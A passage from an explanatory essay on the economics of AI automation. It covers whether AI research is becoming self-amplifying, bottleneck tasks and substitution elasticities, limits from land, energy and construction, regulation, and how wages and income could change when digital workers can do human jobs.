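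Better tools, such as accurate simulators, can raise the number of researchers who can usefully work at once. If the tools improve as fast as the research workforce grows, the usual condition for an explosion still holds. If they improve more slowly than the workforce but faster than the technology itself, the explosion comes later. If they improve only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it keep rising. We can't predict which of these will happen from past values of *r*, because those values come from a time when researchers were scarce. The limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once matters most during a sudden surge, which is when the models predict the fastest progress.

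Some knowledge comes only from doing the work. Engineers at a chip plant learn from its defects, and a company that wants to automate bookkeeping may need records of how bookkeepers handle unusual cases. If a lack of such information limits progress, adding more digital researchers to the same economy would achieve little. This is a serious objection to an explosion driven by software alone. It is a weaker objection to one driven by automating both research and production, because growing output would also supply more experience to learn from.

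Faster research could also weaken the incentive to invent. If a new drug costs $50 million to develop and earns $10 million a year, it pays for itself only if nothing replaces it for five years. Faster research could produce a better drug after one year. Trammell and Korinek describe a model by Aghion, Jones and Jones in which growth falls when AI speeds up one of two stages of invention, because each success at the other stage earns profits for a shorter time. The effect would be weaker if digital researchers also made inventions much cheaper. At $5 million, the same drug would be worth developing even if it lasted only a year. Governments can also pay for research that no company finds profitable.

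### Whether the loop is already running

Companies that build AI now use it in much of their own research. In September 2026, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced that it had an "automated research intern", a system that completes clearly specified research tasks under human direction, some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated researcher, still under human supervision, by March 2028. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that people still decide what needs doing, and that the company's figure of 3.1 workdays measures how much work it hands to AI agents, not how many researchers they could replace. By the definition used here, the intern is still a tool and not a digital worker.

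Engineers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, according to company figures cited in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026). Lines of code are a poor measure of discoveries. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of the code has become the constraint. If writing code took half of an engineer's time and now takes an eighth as long, the whole job goes only about 1.8 times as fast.

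Surveys suggest similarly modest gains. Anthropic's staff reported that Claude made them about four times as productive, though Cunningham and his co-authors think this is very likely an overestimate. Technical workers surveyed by METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times.

Outside tests of AI-run research have had mixed results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Success rose from about 20% in 2024 to nearly the maximum fifteen months later. But reproducing a result is much easier than deciding what to study. Cunningham and his co-authors cite two experiments that go further. In one, reviewers rated AI-generated research ideas highly compared with human ones. In the other, researchers let AI systems attempt four projects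 on their own and found weaknesses in both judgment and execution.

Cunningham and colleagues also try to calculate whether AI progress could keep accelerating if the number of human researchers and computing power stopped growing. They estimate that AI software has become about three times as efficient each year while research inputs have also tripled, which gives an *r* of 1. Tripling efficiency adds about 7 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score of AI ability. For the loop to sustain itself, those 7 points must make research about three times as productive, or roughly 15% more productive per point.

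Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Even if Claude's help went from adding nothing to quadrupling research productivity over that period, productivity rose by only about 9% per point. METR's survey figures would imply 2% to 4% per point. Reaching the threshold would require a roughly tenfold gain over those 16 points.

This apparently comfortable margin depends on the estimate of software progress. Cunningham and his co-authors also cite an estimate that efficiency improves tenfold a year rather than threefold. If research inputs still only tripled, *r* would be about 2 and the threshold would fall to about 7% per point, below the 9% that Anthropic's survey implies but above METR's figures. Cunningham and his co-authors also expect the gain per point to rise. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research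 computing used for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

Estimates could also overstate the effect of better software. Many past software improvements worked well only with large amounts of computing power, so better software might achieve much less if the supply of chips stopped growing.

We can't tell whether AI progress has become self-amplifying just by watching models improve. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) shows in a simple model that progress can be rapid without a self-amplifying loop, and that the loop can become self-amplifying before anyone sees progress accelerate. If companies share improvements, the industry as a whole can also cross that threshold before any single company does.

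Even if AI speeds up research, it might do so only in some areas. AI systems improve most easily at tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as making programs run faster, and some of those tasks leave little room for improvement. If two necessary processes each use half of a company's computing power, making one of them a thousand times as efficient saves only about half the total. To save much more, the company has to improve the other process, which may require judgment that its AI still lacks.

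The wider loop, in which research raises output and output pays for more research, has barely started. AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year, but they still pay for much of their research with investors' money. Cunningham and his co-authors cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

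## Tasks, materials and rules that could hold growth back

The weaving village's dyers could handle only 200 bolts a year. That made dyeing a bottleneck task, meaning that output can't keep growing unless more of that task gets done, however plentiful everything else is. The argument's fourth premise is that no such limit will soon stop an economy of digital workers from growing. The limit could be a job that machines can't do, a shortage of land or electricity, or a law that requires a person to do the work.

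### Why output follows the scarcest task

Most economies are less rigid than the village. If dyeing becomes expensive, people can wear more undyed cloth. Economists measure this flexibility by the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage by which buyers shift their mix of two inputs when the relative price changes by 1%. In the village, σ is zero. If σ is below 1, output stays limited as long as any essential input is limited. Many formulas use ρ instead, which equals (σ − 1)/σ. A σ of one half is therefore a ρ of −1, and a σ of one third is a ρ of −2.

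When ρ is −1, tasks combine like the stages of a car journey. A driver who covered 90% of the distance instantly would still need a tenth of the usual time for the rest, so the average speed would rise only tenfold. Output would also rise tenfold if machines did 90% of the economy's tasks instantly and the same people kept doing the rest. But the people who used to do the automated tasks could help with the remaining tenth. If they were all good at it, that work would go ten times as fast, and output would rise a hundredfold.

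Erdil and Besiroglu give the general formula. If a fraction f of tasks stays human and ρ is negative, output is multiplied by

f^((1−ρ)/ρ)

With f at 0.1, the gain is 100-fold when ρ is −1 and about 32-fold when ρ is −2. If nobody changes jobs, the gain is only f^(1/ρ).

| Tasks left to people | ρ = −1, people move | ρ = −2, people move | ρ = −1, nobody moves | ρ = −2, nobody moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
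| 5% | 400 | 89 | 20 | 4.5 |
| 10% | 100 | 32 | 10 | 3.2 |
| 25% | 16 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| 67% | 2.3 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.2 |

In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimate how much output would rise if machines became infinitely good at all cognitive work, which they take to be a third of the economy. With σ at 0.3 and everything else unchanged, the increase is just 18%, close to the figure in the bottom right corner of the table. If machines became infinitely good only at what software does today, about 2% of the economy, output would rise by at most 2%, provided σ is one half or less.

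The 18% and the hundredfold gain come from nearly the same mathematics, but with different assumptions about how much work machines take over, how easily more of one task can make up for less of another, and whether people change jobs. An accountant can't become an electrician in a month, so the lower figures are the better guide to the first few years. Over 20 years many people could retrain, though probably few would be as good as those already doing the job.

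Economists disagree about σ as well. Erdil and Besiroglu consider a σ of one third pessimistic, because they rely on estimates of 0.45 to 0.87 for how easily capital replaces labor in the United States. Jones and Tonetti cite an estimate of 0.3 from a review of many such studies. They add that σ between tasks must be lower than σ between capital and labor, because σ between capital and labor also reflects firms handing whole tasks over to machines.

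Computing power has grown enormously since 2000, but the share of American business income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3% to 3.0%. If computing could easily replace other inputs, that share should have risen. The fall is good evidence that the tasks computers already do are poor substitutes for other tasks, but weaker evidence about machines that could do those other tasks themselves.

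### How fast machines would have to take over

A hundredfold gain adds about 26% a year to growth if it is spread evenly over 20 years, and about 10% if spread over 50. The 32-fold gain adds about 19% over 20 years and 7% over 50. Growth from this source alone would average more than 30% a year only if the hundredfold gain took less than 18 years.

But growth can accelerate even when tasks are automated at a steady pace. With ρ at −1, reducing the human share of tasks from 50% to 49% raises output by 4%, while reducing it from 11% to 10% raises output by 21%. If machines took over 90% of tasks in equal steps over 50 years, growth would start below 4% a year and reach 39% in the last year. A long period of modest growth is therefore weak evidence against a later acceleration.

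All these gains assume that machines can put unlimited work into every task they take over, so the formula overstates them. If machines put in only ten times as much work as people did before, then with f at 0.1 and ρ at −1, output rises tenfold instead of a hundredfold. If they put in a hundred times as much, output still rises only about 53-fold, and that would take 90 digital workers for every human worker, or roughly 300 billion in all. Trammell and Korinek estimate that the Nvidia chips of early 2026 could run 10 million digital workers. If that number kept doubling every ten months, it would reach 300 billion in about 12 years.

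With σ at 0.3, growth of 30% a year would require machines to take over about a sixth of the remaining human tasks every year, which is much faster than the estimated historical pace. Jones and Tonetti estimate that people still did 67% of the tasks in American business in 1950 and 19% in 2023, which means that machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year. In the computer industry the figure was about 4%. These figures are rough, because Jones and Tonetti got them by asking ChatGPT to list each industry's tasks and estimate when machines took them over, a measurement they call "heroic". But even if the true rate were twice as high, it would be far below a sixth.

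They then simulate an economy in which automation produces more ideas and ideas allow more automation. If machines keep improving at the pace typical of American business, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and incomes in 2060 are 13% above the old trend. In this case, whether machines can eventually do every task makes no visible difference for 75 years. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040. In the model, income then becomes infinite by about 2060, unless humans must always do some tasks.

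Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, concludes that growth can't speed up much until machines have taken over the vast majority of these "weak links". Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) finds his reasons strong. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces much of the gap between economists' and AI researchers' forecasts to this one idea. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *Weak links and limits to economic growth*, forecasts growth of at least 30% by 2040, expecting automation to arrive earlier than in even the fastest of the simulations.

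The forecasters mainly disagree about how soon machines will be able to do the remaining tasks. Both simulations use the past rate at which machines replaced people, one task at a time. A digital worker that could do a whole job would take over many tasks at once, so that rate may be a poor guide. But if digital workers can do most of a job and still need a person for the rest, weak links are a good reason to expect only modest growth.

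### Work that people keep for themselves

Some tasks might stay human because customers want a person to do them, just as people still pay to watch human chess champions even though computers play better. In Hanson's model, a 5% share for human labor slows growth only moderately. But in Jones and Tonetti's model, if machines can never do 5% of tasks, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people improve at those tasks, perhaps 0.5% a year.

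The same 5% has such different effects because σ is 1 in Hanson's formula, so ever cheaper machine-made goods can keep making up for the scarcity of human services. If σ is below 1, they can't keep doing so, but growth could still be very fast before it slowed. Erdil and Besiroglu think a σ of 0.7 is realistic for consumers. At that value, output could rise more than two thousandfold with 10% of tasks left to humans, if people moved into the remaining jobs.

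In *We Won’t be Missed*, the economist Pascual Restrepo (2025) calls work a bottleneck if output can't grow without limit unless the amount of that work, or the value of one more hour of it, does too. Work is supplementary if output can grow without limit while both stay limited. Producing energy and delivering goods are probably bottlenecks, while hospitality and crafts may be supplementary. Suppose a town has ten violinists. They hold back the town's growth if households would give up an ever larger amount of everything else to hear them, but not if each household would never pay more than $1,000 for a concert, however rich it became.

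Restrepo assumes that machines will eventually be able to do every kind of work using a finite amount of computing power, and that computing power will grow without limit. He proves that machines then end up doing some of every kind of bottleneck work. If they did only half the kinds, output from that half would keep growing while output from the human half stayed fixed. An extra hour of work in the human half would eventually become valuable enough to justify using computers there, however inefficient they were. People might still be the only ones doing supplementary work, but output would grow as fast as computing power, or faster if machines also did research. With machines doing research, if computing power grew by 30% a year and returns to research were one third, output would grow by 40% a year.

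Restrepo's result is a strong answer to the claim that some human task will always hold growth back, but it doesn't tell us when the bottlenecks disappear. In *Discussion*, a published reply, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) give a reason to doubt the result and a reason to believe it. They doubt that computers could ever replace athletes, because human struggle is what makes sport worth watching. But they point out that machines don't need to do every task, only a set that lets output keep growing while the others stay fixed.

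Their more serious objection is that Restrepo assumes computing power will keep growing. The performance a dollar buys in ordinary processors improved by 48% a year in 1994–2004, but by only 8% a year in 2008–2013. AI chips have kept improving for longer, but the components of both kinds of chip are approaching the size of atoms. If the cost of doing a task by computer falls too slowly, people may never find it worth buying enough chips, and computing power would stop growing well before machines had taken over every task.

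According to an analysis that Thompson and his co-authors mention, human workers would remain cheaper for decades in jobs that computer vision can already do, even if the cost of automation halved every year. A cost that halves every year falls about a thousandfold in a decade, so many of these must be jobs where a special system would cost vastly more than the little work it saves. A digital worker that could learn any job would not need a new system for each one.

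New kinds of human work may also keep appearing, as web development did. Trammell and Korinek warn that counting today's tasks can therefore make full automation look closer than it is. But people have a limited set of abilities, and a machine that had all of them could do the new jobs too.

### Land, energy and materials

Even if machines could do every task, they would need somewhere to stand and something to run on. With T for land and other natural resources, and K again including digital workers, output is

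Y = A·K^a·T^(1−a)

In a competitive economy, 1 − a is the share of income that goes to the fixed factor. Because T doesn't grow, output grows at the rate of technology plus *a* times the rate of K. In the long run K grows as fast as output, so, writing g for growth of output and g_A for growth of technology,

g = g_A + a·g, which gives g = g_A/(1 − a)

Long-run output growth equals technology growth divided by the fixed factor's share of income. Natural resources account for less than 5% of income today. With a share of 5%, output grows 20 times as fast as technology, so technology growth of 1% a year gives output growth of 20%, and 1.5% gives 30%. The multiplier falls to 10 if the share is 10%, and to a little over 4 with Hanson's exponents.

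The formula gives the long-run growth rate, which an economy could take a long time to reach. Suppose technology grows by 1% a year, people save a fifth of output, and a twentieth of all equipment wears out each year. If the economy starts with three units of capital for each unit of yearly output, growth begins at 2.6% and takes more than a century to reach 10%. If digital workers are cheap enough that each unit of investment produces 1.5 units of output a year, as in Erdil and Besiroglu's central case, growth starts at about 25% and slows toward 20%. Growth in the early years therefore depends more on the price of digital workers than on land.

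The formula also assumes that other inputs can always partly make up for scarce resources. If they can't, resources could limit growth even if they earn only 5% of income today. The village's wool might cost almost nothing until the 300th bolt and then stop all growth. If σ is one half and a fixed supply of resources now earns 5% of income, output could rise at most 20-fold, which would take about 11 years at 30% growth a year.

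But most resources aren't fixed in this strict sense. Trammell and Korinek point out that rare-earth metals occur in low concentrations almost everywhere in the Earth's crust, so people can mine more if they have enough energy. The sunlight reaching the surface carries more than 5,000 times as much energy as people use. Solar panels that covered 1% of the planet and converted a fifth of the sunlight hitting them would supply about ten times present use. If energy use grew by 30% a year, it would reach that level within nine years.

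Land leaves similar room for growth. According to Erdil and Besiroglu, about 1.5 million of the world's 100 million square kilometers of habitable land are built up. If built-up land had to expand in proportion to output, growth of 30% a year would cover all habitable land, including fields and forests, in 16 years. People would presumably object or build upward long before then.

Thompson and his co-authors are right that work alone can't produce materials or space, so an economy of digital workers would have to find ways to use less of them. Growth might also run into a limit nobody has thought of. Erdil and Besiroglu note that growth has become about 30 times faster since the first farming societies and has met one new obstacle in that time, slow population growth. From this they calculate a 40% chance of meeting another before growth speeds up tenfold again, though their final estimate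 is much lower. One past obstacle is too little evidence for a figure as precise as 40%.

### How fast people can build chips, power stations and robots

Sunlight and land leave room for decades of rapid growth at most, but construction could hold growth back from the start.

| | Doubling time | Time to grow 100-fold |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's installed computing power, six years to early 2026 | 10 months | 5.5 years |
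| World economy at 30% a year | 2.6 years | 18 years |
| China's economy at its peak rate | 5 years | 33 years |
| The world's robots, most recent doubling | 6 years | 40 years |

Computing power has been growing much faster than explosive economic growth would require. But it started from a small base, and it can't keep growing at this pace without far more electricity. On the newest chips, 10 million digital workers would draw about 3.6 gigawatts. If their number kept doubling every ten months for ten more years, there would be 41 billion of them, a dozen for every human worker. At the same efficiency they would draw nearly 15,000 gigawatts, most of the energy the world uses today. Better chips would reduce this, but electricity generation would still have to grow much faster than it ever has.

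Robots are further behind. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* explains that, unlike copies of a program, millions of humanoid robots would take years to make even after engineers had perfected the design. Complex factories also take longer to build than AI systems take to train. So for a while there might be plenty of digital accountants and engineers but too few robots to do physical work such as plumbing.

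People could do much of that work in the meantime. *The Industrial Explosion* estimates that AI could raise physical output about tenfold by directing human workers, because they would be more productive, their organizations would be better run, and many people would move from offices to manual jobs. The largest factor, a threefold gain from better-run organizations, is a guess. If robot factories also made ten times as many robots, the number of robots could double within one year instead of six. But a tenfold increase would require new factories, mines and power lines, and people would have to build the first of them.

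The six-year doubling time also partly reflects low demand, since today's robots can do few jobs. Manufacturers might expand much faster if every robot paid for itself in a year. But no large economy has increased all its capital at 30% a year, which is better evidence of a limit than the doubling time.

### Rules and deliberate restraint

Governments could slow growth by keeping certain tasks human. A law might require a doctor to approve every treatment or a judge to decide every case, even if a digital worker could do the job better. Such rules raise f in the table of gains. If they kept 25% of tasks human and ρ was −2, automation could raise output at most eightfold, or 11% a year over 20 years.

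Governments could also restrict the machines themselves. Erdil and Besiroglu suggest limits on the largest training runs, in which developers use enormous numbers of chips to create a new system, and strict copyright rules on training data. Limits on training runs get harder to enforce as software improves. By one estimate they cite, the computing needed to reach a given ability halves every nine months. At that rate, if a government banned training runs above 10^27 operations, developers could achieve the same results with about 10^25 operations five years later.

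This objection is weaker against rules about using digital workers than against rules about training them. Someone might train a system in secret, but nobody could hide the power stations and data centers that hundreds of millions of digital workers would need, so a government that wanted to limit their number could find those sites.

Rules that restrain growth would be hard to sustain, mainly because a country that followed them could fall far behind one that didn't. If one country grew by 3% a year and a rival that started at the same size grew by 30%, the rival's economy would be about ten times as large after a decade. The rival could spend the difference on its army. Erdil and Besiroglu therefore expect AI rules to resemble nuclear arms control, which has been imperfect, more than the regulation of nuclear power. They think regulation is unlikely to prevent explosive growth, partly because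 Britain's ban on exporting machinery failed.

They may underestimate rules somewhat, because a rule can matter without being permanent or global. The premise is only that nothing limits growth *soon*. If the few countries that can make advanced chips agreed to limit the number of chips for 20 years, growth would be slower for those 20 years. Ordinary planning laws could have a similar effect without any agreement if each new power station needed years of permits. But voters and firms would see how much they were giving up, so any such limit would be under constant pressure.

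Companies may also limit automation for their own reasons. A firm that can't trust a digital worker to follow instructions won't put it in charge of a chemical plant, even if the law allows it. If firms throughout the economy kept people in key decisions for this reason, it would limit growth in the same way as tasks that machines can't do. Unlike a treaty, this would require no coordination, because each firm would be protecting itself. Erdil and Besiroglu consider it quite plausible that growth would stay below 30% if unreliable systems left a quarter of tasks to people and σ was about one third, though they doubt that both would be true.

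Overall, they think explosive growth this century is about as likely as not if AI can do nearly all work. They warn against treating the obstacles as independent, because a digital workforce clever enough to get around one shortage would probably get around others. For example, better engineers could design both cheaper robots and more efficient solar panels. Laws are a partial exception, since people could keep a limit in place even after engineers had made it unnecessary.

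## Human wages when a machine can do the same work

When only people can do a job, employers have to compete for a limited number of workers, which raises wages. Once a firm can buy a digital worker for the same job, it won't pay a human more than the digital worker costs for the same amount of work. By the earlier estimate, a brain's worth of computation costs about $15,500 a year at 2026 prices, and hardware that runs day and night can do the work of more than four people. A human bookkeeper competing with it could therefore earn at most about $3,500 a year.

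That is too low as a forecast, because sellers could charge far more for a chip that could do $50,000 worth of bookkeeping than it cost to make, until chip factories caught up with demand. In an essay on full automation and wages, Trammell argues that people overlook this when they ask who would hire them if a robot could do the job for a kilowatt-hour of electricity. If a kilowatt-hour could power a day's work, power companies could charge much more for it.

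Even after supply caught up, a machine's yearly cost would include the return its buyer could have earned on another investment. Suppose a robot costs $100,000 and other investments return 10% a year. The robot costs its owner $10,000 a year, leaving out wear and electricity, and a person who does the same work can earn the same amount. Now suppose the price of robots halves. In one of Trammell and Korinek's models, if output rises with the 0.3 power of equipment, cheaper robots push the return on all investments up to 16.2%. The robot then costs about $8,100 a year, instead of the $5,000 it would have cost if the return had stayed at 10%. The human wage falls by 19%, which a 23% improvement in general technology would offset.

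### When more machines raise wages

If immigrants with the same skills as the existing population double the workforce of the country with 100 people and 300 units of equipment, each worker has half as much equipment and wages fall by 19%. The original workers' total pay drops from 70 units to 57, while income from equipment rises from 30 to 49.

Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, prove that when one more unit of machine labor arrives, existing workers lose exactly what the owners of equipment gain. But higher returns give the owners a reason to buy more equipment. Once the country has 600 units of equipment, the original workers again earn 70. Robots that are perfect substitutes for people would have the same effect. Output is now 200, so the labor share has fallen from 70% to 35% although nobody's pay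 has changed. Korinek and Stiglitz cite research suggesting that the adjustment could take decades.

If the newcomers have different skills, the original workers gain as a group, although those who do what the newcomers do best may lose. Machines that are imperfect substitutes for people raise wages for the same reason. They make most things plentiful, so what people add becomes relatively scarce.

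There is some evidence that automation has already raised wages. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, estimate that labor's falling share of income accounted for 16% of the growth in American real wages between 1954 and 2019. They also estimate that further automation would raise wages in all twelve industrial countries they studied. But machines in those economies still needed people to work with them, so the estimates are weak evidence of how wages would change if machines could work without people.

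The table compares three cases for 100 people who could make 100 units a year without machines. People's own productivity is the same in all three. The first column of wages uses a simple formula from Trammell, with an elasticity of substitution between people and machines of 2. The last assumes that land earns 5% of income.

| Output machines could make alone | Wage, imperfect substitutes | Wage, perfect substitutes | Wage, perfect substitutes and scarce land |
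|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 550 | 100 | 82 |
| 1,000,000 | 5,050 | 100 | 65 |

In the first case, the wage rises about fiftyfold while the labor share falls from 50% to 1%, so a sharply falling labor share is not evidence that workers are getting poorer.

Limited land lowers wages because every additional worker, human or digital, leaves less of it for the others. If land earned a third of income, as Kremer allowed for preindustrial economies, the wage in the bottom row would fall by 94% instead of 35%. A little complementarity between humans and machines would prevent this. By Trammell and Korinek's formula, wages still rise with the number of machines as long as the elasticity of substitution between the two is below 20 if land earns 5% of income, or below 3 if it earns a third.

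If land is scarce and digital workers are perfect substitutes for humans, better technology raises wages only temporarily. Each improvement raises what a worker can produce, which makes it profitable to build more digital workers until crowding brings the wage back down. This is the Malthusian regime, except that the population grows by building machines rather than having children. The wage returns to the level that covers a digital worker's subsistence cost and pays its investors an acceptable return, whether or not a human can live on it.

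Scarce land can also hurt workers whose pay hasn't fallen. Korinek and Stiglitz give the example of a city where people who live on rents and profits buy the homes near the center. Workers then have to live farther out and commute longer.

### How machines can take equipment away from people

Wages can fall even if land is plentiful. A lender who can earn 30% a year from a fully automated factory won't finance a carpenter's workshop that returns 10%. The carpenter has to manage with the few tools that add the most to her output, so she produces and earns less. Trammell and Korinek call technology with this effect "labor-depleting".

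In one example, machines alone make some goods, and people using equipment make others. If output in the human sector rises with the 0.3 power of equipment, doubling the efficiency of the machine-only sector eventually lowers wages by 26%, and a tenfold improvement lowers them by 63%. Wages rise only if the technology people use improves at least 43% as fast as the technology that replaces them.

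This case weakens the usual economic argument that more capital must help workers. Trammell says economists in particular tend to overlook it, because their simpler models treat all capital as one thing. If investors can fund either a lathe for a carpenter or a robot, an improvement in robots can lead them to fund the robot instead of the lathe.

### The race between automation and investment

The cases so far compare fixed degrees of substitution, but machines would probably take over work one task at a time. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) model this by ranking tasks according to how much computation a machine needs to do them. Walking over rough ground, which people find easy, takes far more computation than adding up a column of numbers. As computing improves, machines can do tasks further along the ranking.

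Suppose an economy has eleven equally important tasks, ten units of machinery and one unit of labor. While machines can do only a few of the tasks, those tasks have plenty of machinery and the rest have little labor, so wages are high. Each time machines take over another task, people can concentrate on fewer tasks and get more done in each, which raises output and, at first, wages. But once machines can do ten of the eleven, there is one unit of machinery for each of those tasks and one unit of labor for the last. Labor is then no scarcer per task than machinery, so a unit of each earns the same.

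Wages can fall suddenly. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples, which also has ten units of machinery per unit of labor, wages rise steeply until machines can do about 80% of tasks, then drop by about 85% before machines can do 91%.

Investment raises wages because more machinery makes labor scarce again, provided some tasks still need people. The long-run result depends on whether machines take over tasks faster than investors can build machinery. With Korinek and Suh's figures, if machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, wages grow by 2% a year. At 9%, wages grow by 18% a year, the fastest rate possible in the model. At 15%, wage growth drops to 6%. If machines take over more than 18% of the remaining tasks each year, wages collapse and then stay flat.

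Jones and Tonetti roughly estimated that American business automated 1.7% of its not-yet-automated tasks a year, far below the rate at which automation starts to slow wage growth. On these figures, workers would benefit if automation sped up several-fold, but a twelvefold speedup would be disastrous for them.

Wages can rise forever in this model only if there is no limit to how much computation human tasks require. If there is a limit, machines can eventually do every task and wages collapse, however much people save. Korinek and Suh think there may be a limit because the brain can do only a finite amount of computation.

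They simulate four possibilities:

| Pace of automation | What happens to wages |
|---|---|
| 1% of remaining tasks a year, with no last task | Rise along with output, at about 2% a year |
| All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before machines can do everything |
| All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| A sudden burst, then a long tail of harder tasks | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

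In the second and third cases, output eventually grows by 18% a year. The last case is the most useful for interpreting early evidence, because it means a collapse in wages wouldn't prove that human work had permanently lost its value.

Even in the first case, wages eventually fall if production needs an input in fixed supply, such as minerals. If minerals earn 10% of income, wages peak after about 10 years, and after 25 years labor is no longer scarcer than machinery. That timing is probably too pessimistic, because the only improvement in the simulation is that machines can do more tasks.

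Korinek and Suh also consider "nostalgic jobs", such as priests and judges, that a society keeps for people even when machines could do them. With enough of these jobs, wages can keep growing even after full automation becomes possible. Slowing automation can also raise wages, but the society gives up a growing fraction of its output.

The model makes the level of wages after a collapse look much more certain than it is. Trammell objects that Korinek and Suh had no particular reason for the way they extended today's production function to a world of perfect substitutes. Data from today's economy can show what people and machines produce together, but not what a person would add if machines could do everything that person does. Equally reasonable assumptions can give a much higher wage. Korinek, writing with Trammell, accepts that the result depends on how the transition happens, though both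 regard the initial rise in wages as robust.

### Rising wages and a vanishing labor share

Restrepo also assumes that machines will eventually be able to do all human work, but he expects total wages to end up higher than before. He finds that each person's wage approaches the value of the computation needed to reproduce their work. Suppose a unit of computing power adds $10,000 a year to output, and replacing a nurse takes five units. By working, the nurse frees those five units for other uses, so she earns $50,000 a year even though a machine could do her job.

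The same calculation also limits wages in jobs that nobody automates. If replacing a hotel receptionist would take three units of computing power, the receptionist can't earn more than $30,000, because the hotel would buy the computing power instead. Such jobs might survive indefinitely, but their wages wouldn't rise with the economy.

Output keeps growing as people add computing power, but the value of each unit of computing power settles at a constant level, and the human wage settles with it. If there were 90 digital workers for every human worker, each as productive as a person, humans would do one ninety-first of the work, and the labor share would be about 1%. If each worker, human or digital, produced $50,000 of output a year, annual output per human worker would be about $4.6 million.

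Restrepo argues that total wages shouldn't fall below their old level. If some workers set up a zone without AI and produced exactly as they did before, they would earn their old wages. If the wider economy is competitive and still employs them, their work there must be worth at least as much as in the zone.

The argument requires human skill and computing power to be the only scarce inputs. If the zone also needs land, its members have to outbid an economy full of digital workers for it. Restrepo acknowledges this but adds that wages and income from land, combined, would still rise. The zone would also need looms and tractors, whose owners might get a better return from automated firms. People who already owned their land and tools could keep living as before, but those who rented them might not be able to.

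The argument is also about workers as a group, and individual workers can still lose. Someone with a rare skill earns extra because nobody else can supply it, and loses that premium once machines can do every task that needs it. Restrepo distinguishes two ways this could happen. If software can already do the work but chips are scarce, firms automate gradually, people have time to change jobs, and total wages keep rising. If chips are plentiful and firms are waiting for better software, each breakthrough can suddenly lower some people's wages, while people in jobs that software can't yet do earn large temporary premiums.

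Lichtenberg (2026), in *A Yale economist says AGI won't automate most jobs*, likens the current demand for building trades to the second kind of transition. He reports that construction workers on American data centers earn about $81,800 a year, 32% more than those on other projects, and that some electricians earn $260,000. These wages show how much people can earn by supplying what the machines still require, but a construction boom can raise wages for a while without any change in what software can do.

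### What comparative advantage guarantees

People will always have a comparative advantage in something, which is a common reply to worries about wages, but this doesn't guarantee them a living wage. Similarly, a horse could save a tractor part of a day's work, but that saving didn't always cover the cost of keeping the horse.

Suppose a digital worker can draw in a tenth of a day what takes a person a whole day, and has an even larger advantage at writing contracts. If the person draws, the digital worker has more time for contracts, so both sides can gain from trade. But if a digital worker costs $40 a day, nobody will pay the person more than $4 a day, which won't cover food and housing.

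In the usual textbook account of trade, each side specializes in what it does relatively well. Restrepo points out that when one partner is much larger than the other, it produces both goods, and its costs determine their relative price. If digital workers far outnumbered people, some of them would draw illustrations too, and their costs would determine the price of illustrations.

The essay *AGI Will Not Make Labor Worthless* defends the optimistic view with more than comparative advantage. It argues that better technology will make people more productive and that the owners of AI systems will spend their gains on things humans can provide. It agrees that comparative advantage guarantees work but not wages high enough to buy food. *On Comparative Advantage and AGI* likewise points out that no economic law guarantees a job for everyone who wants one, or pay above any particular level.

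A better version of the argument relies on the scarcity of chips. If digital workers are busy with extremely valuable work, using one to draw illustrations is expensive, and people can charge a lot to draw them instead. Scarcity could keep wages high for years, but it would also make chips very profitable, so investors would build more until profits fell to an ordinary level. High wages would last only if something prevented investors from building more chips, or if there were always equally valuable uses for the extra computing power, as in Restrepo's model.

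People could try to keep their jobs by accepting lower pay. Falling wages give firms less reason to automate, but *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) points out that once wages have fallen close to the cost of AI, even people who still have jobs earn little. They then have little to spend, so demand for what firms sell falls. Below a certain wage there might be no jobs. Korinek and Stiglitz note that people who can't afford enough food don't work well, so employers may not gain from hiring them even at a very low wage.

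Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* gives a rough guess of a 1 in 3 chance that wages will fall that low within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. The case for the longer period is that technology can't improve forever, while land and energy remain scarce. Even 1% growth in productivity for 30,000 years would multiply it by more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Progress must therefore slow eventually, but this argument doesn't establish whether it will slow this century. The probabilities are one person's judgment, and they assume that regulation and a preference for human service might keep wages up for a while.

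### Wages and income

People can live on investment income as well as wages. Suppose automation lowers someone's yearly wage from $50,000 to $10,000 and raises the return on investments from 5% to 20%. Someone with no savings loses four-fifths of their income, but anyone with more than about $267,000 invested comes out ahead immediately. If they reinvest part of the return, they can keep getting richer while their work becomes less valuable.

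Many people have far less than that. Lichtenberg cites Larry Fink, head of the investment company BlackRock, as saying that 40% of Americans have no meaningful exposure to capital markets, and that the richest 1% of households own more than the bottom 90%. A small holding could eventually grow large at high rates of return, but people who have lost most of their wages may have to sell it to pay the rent.

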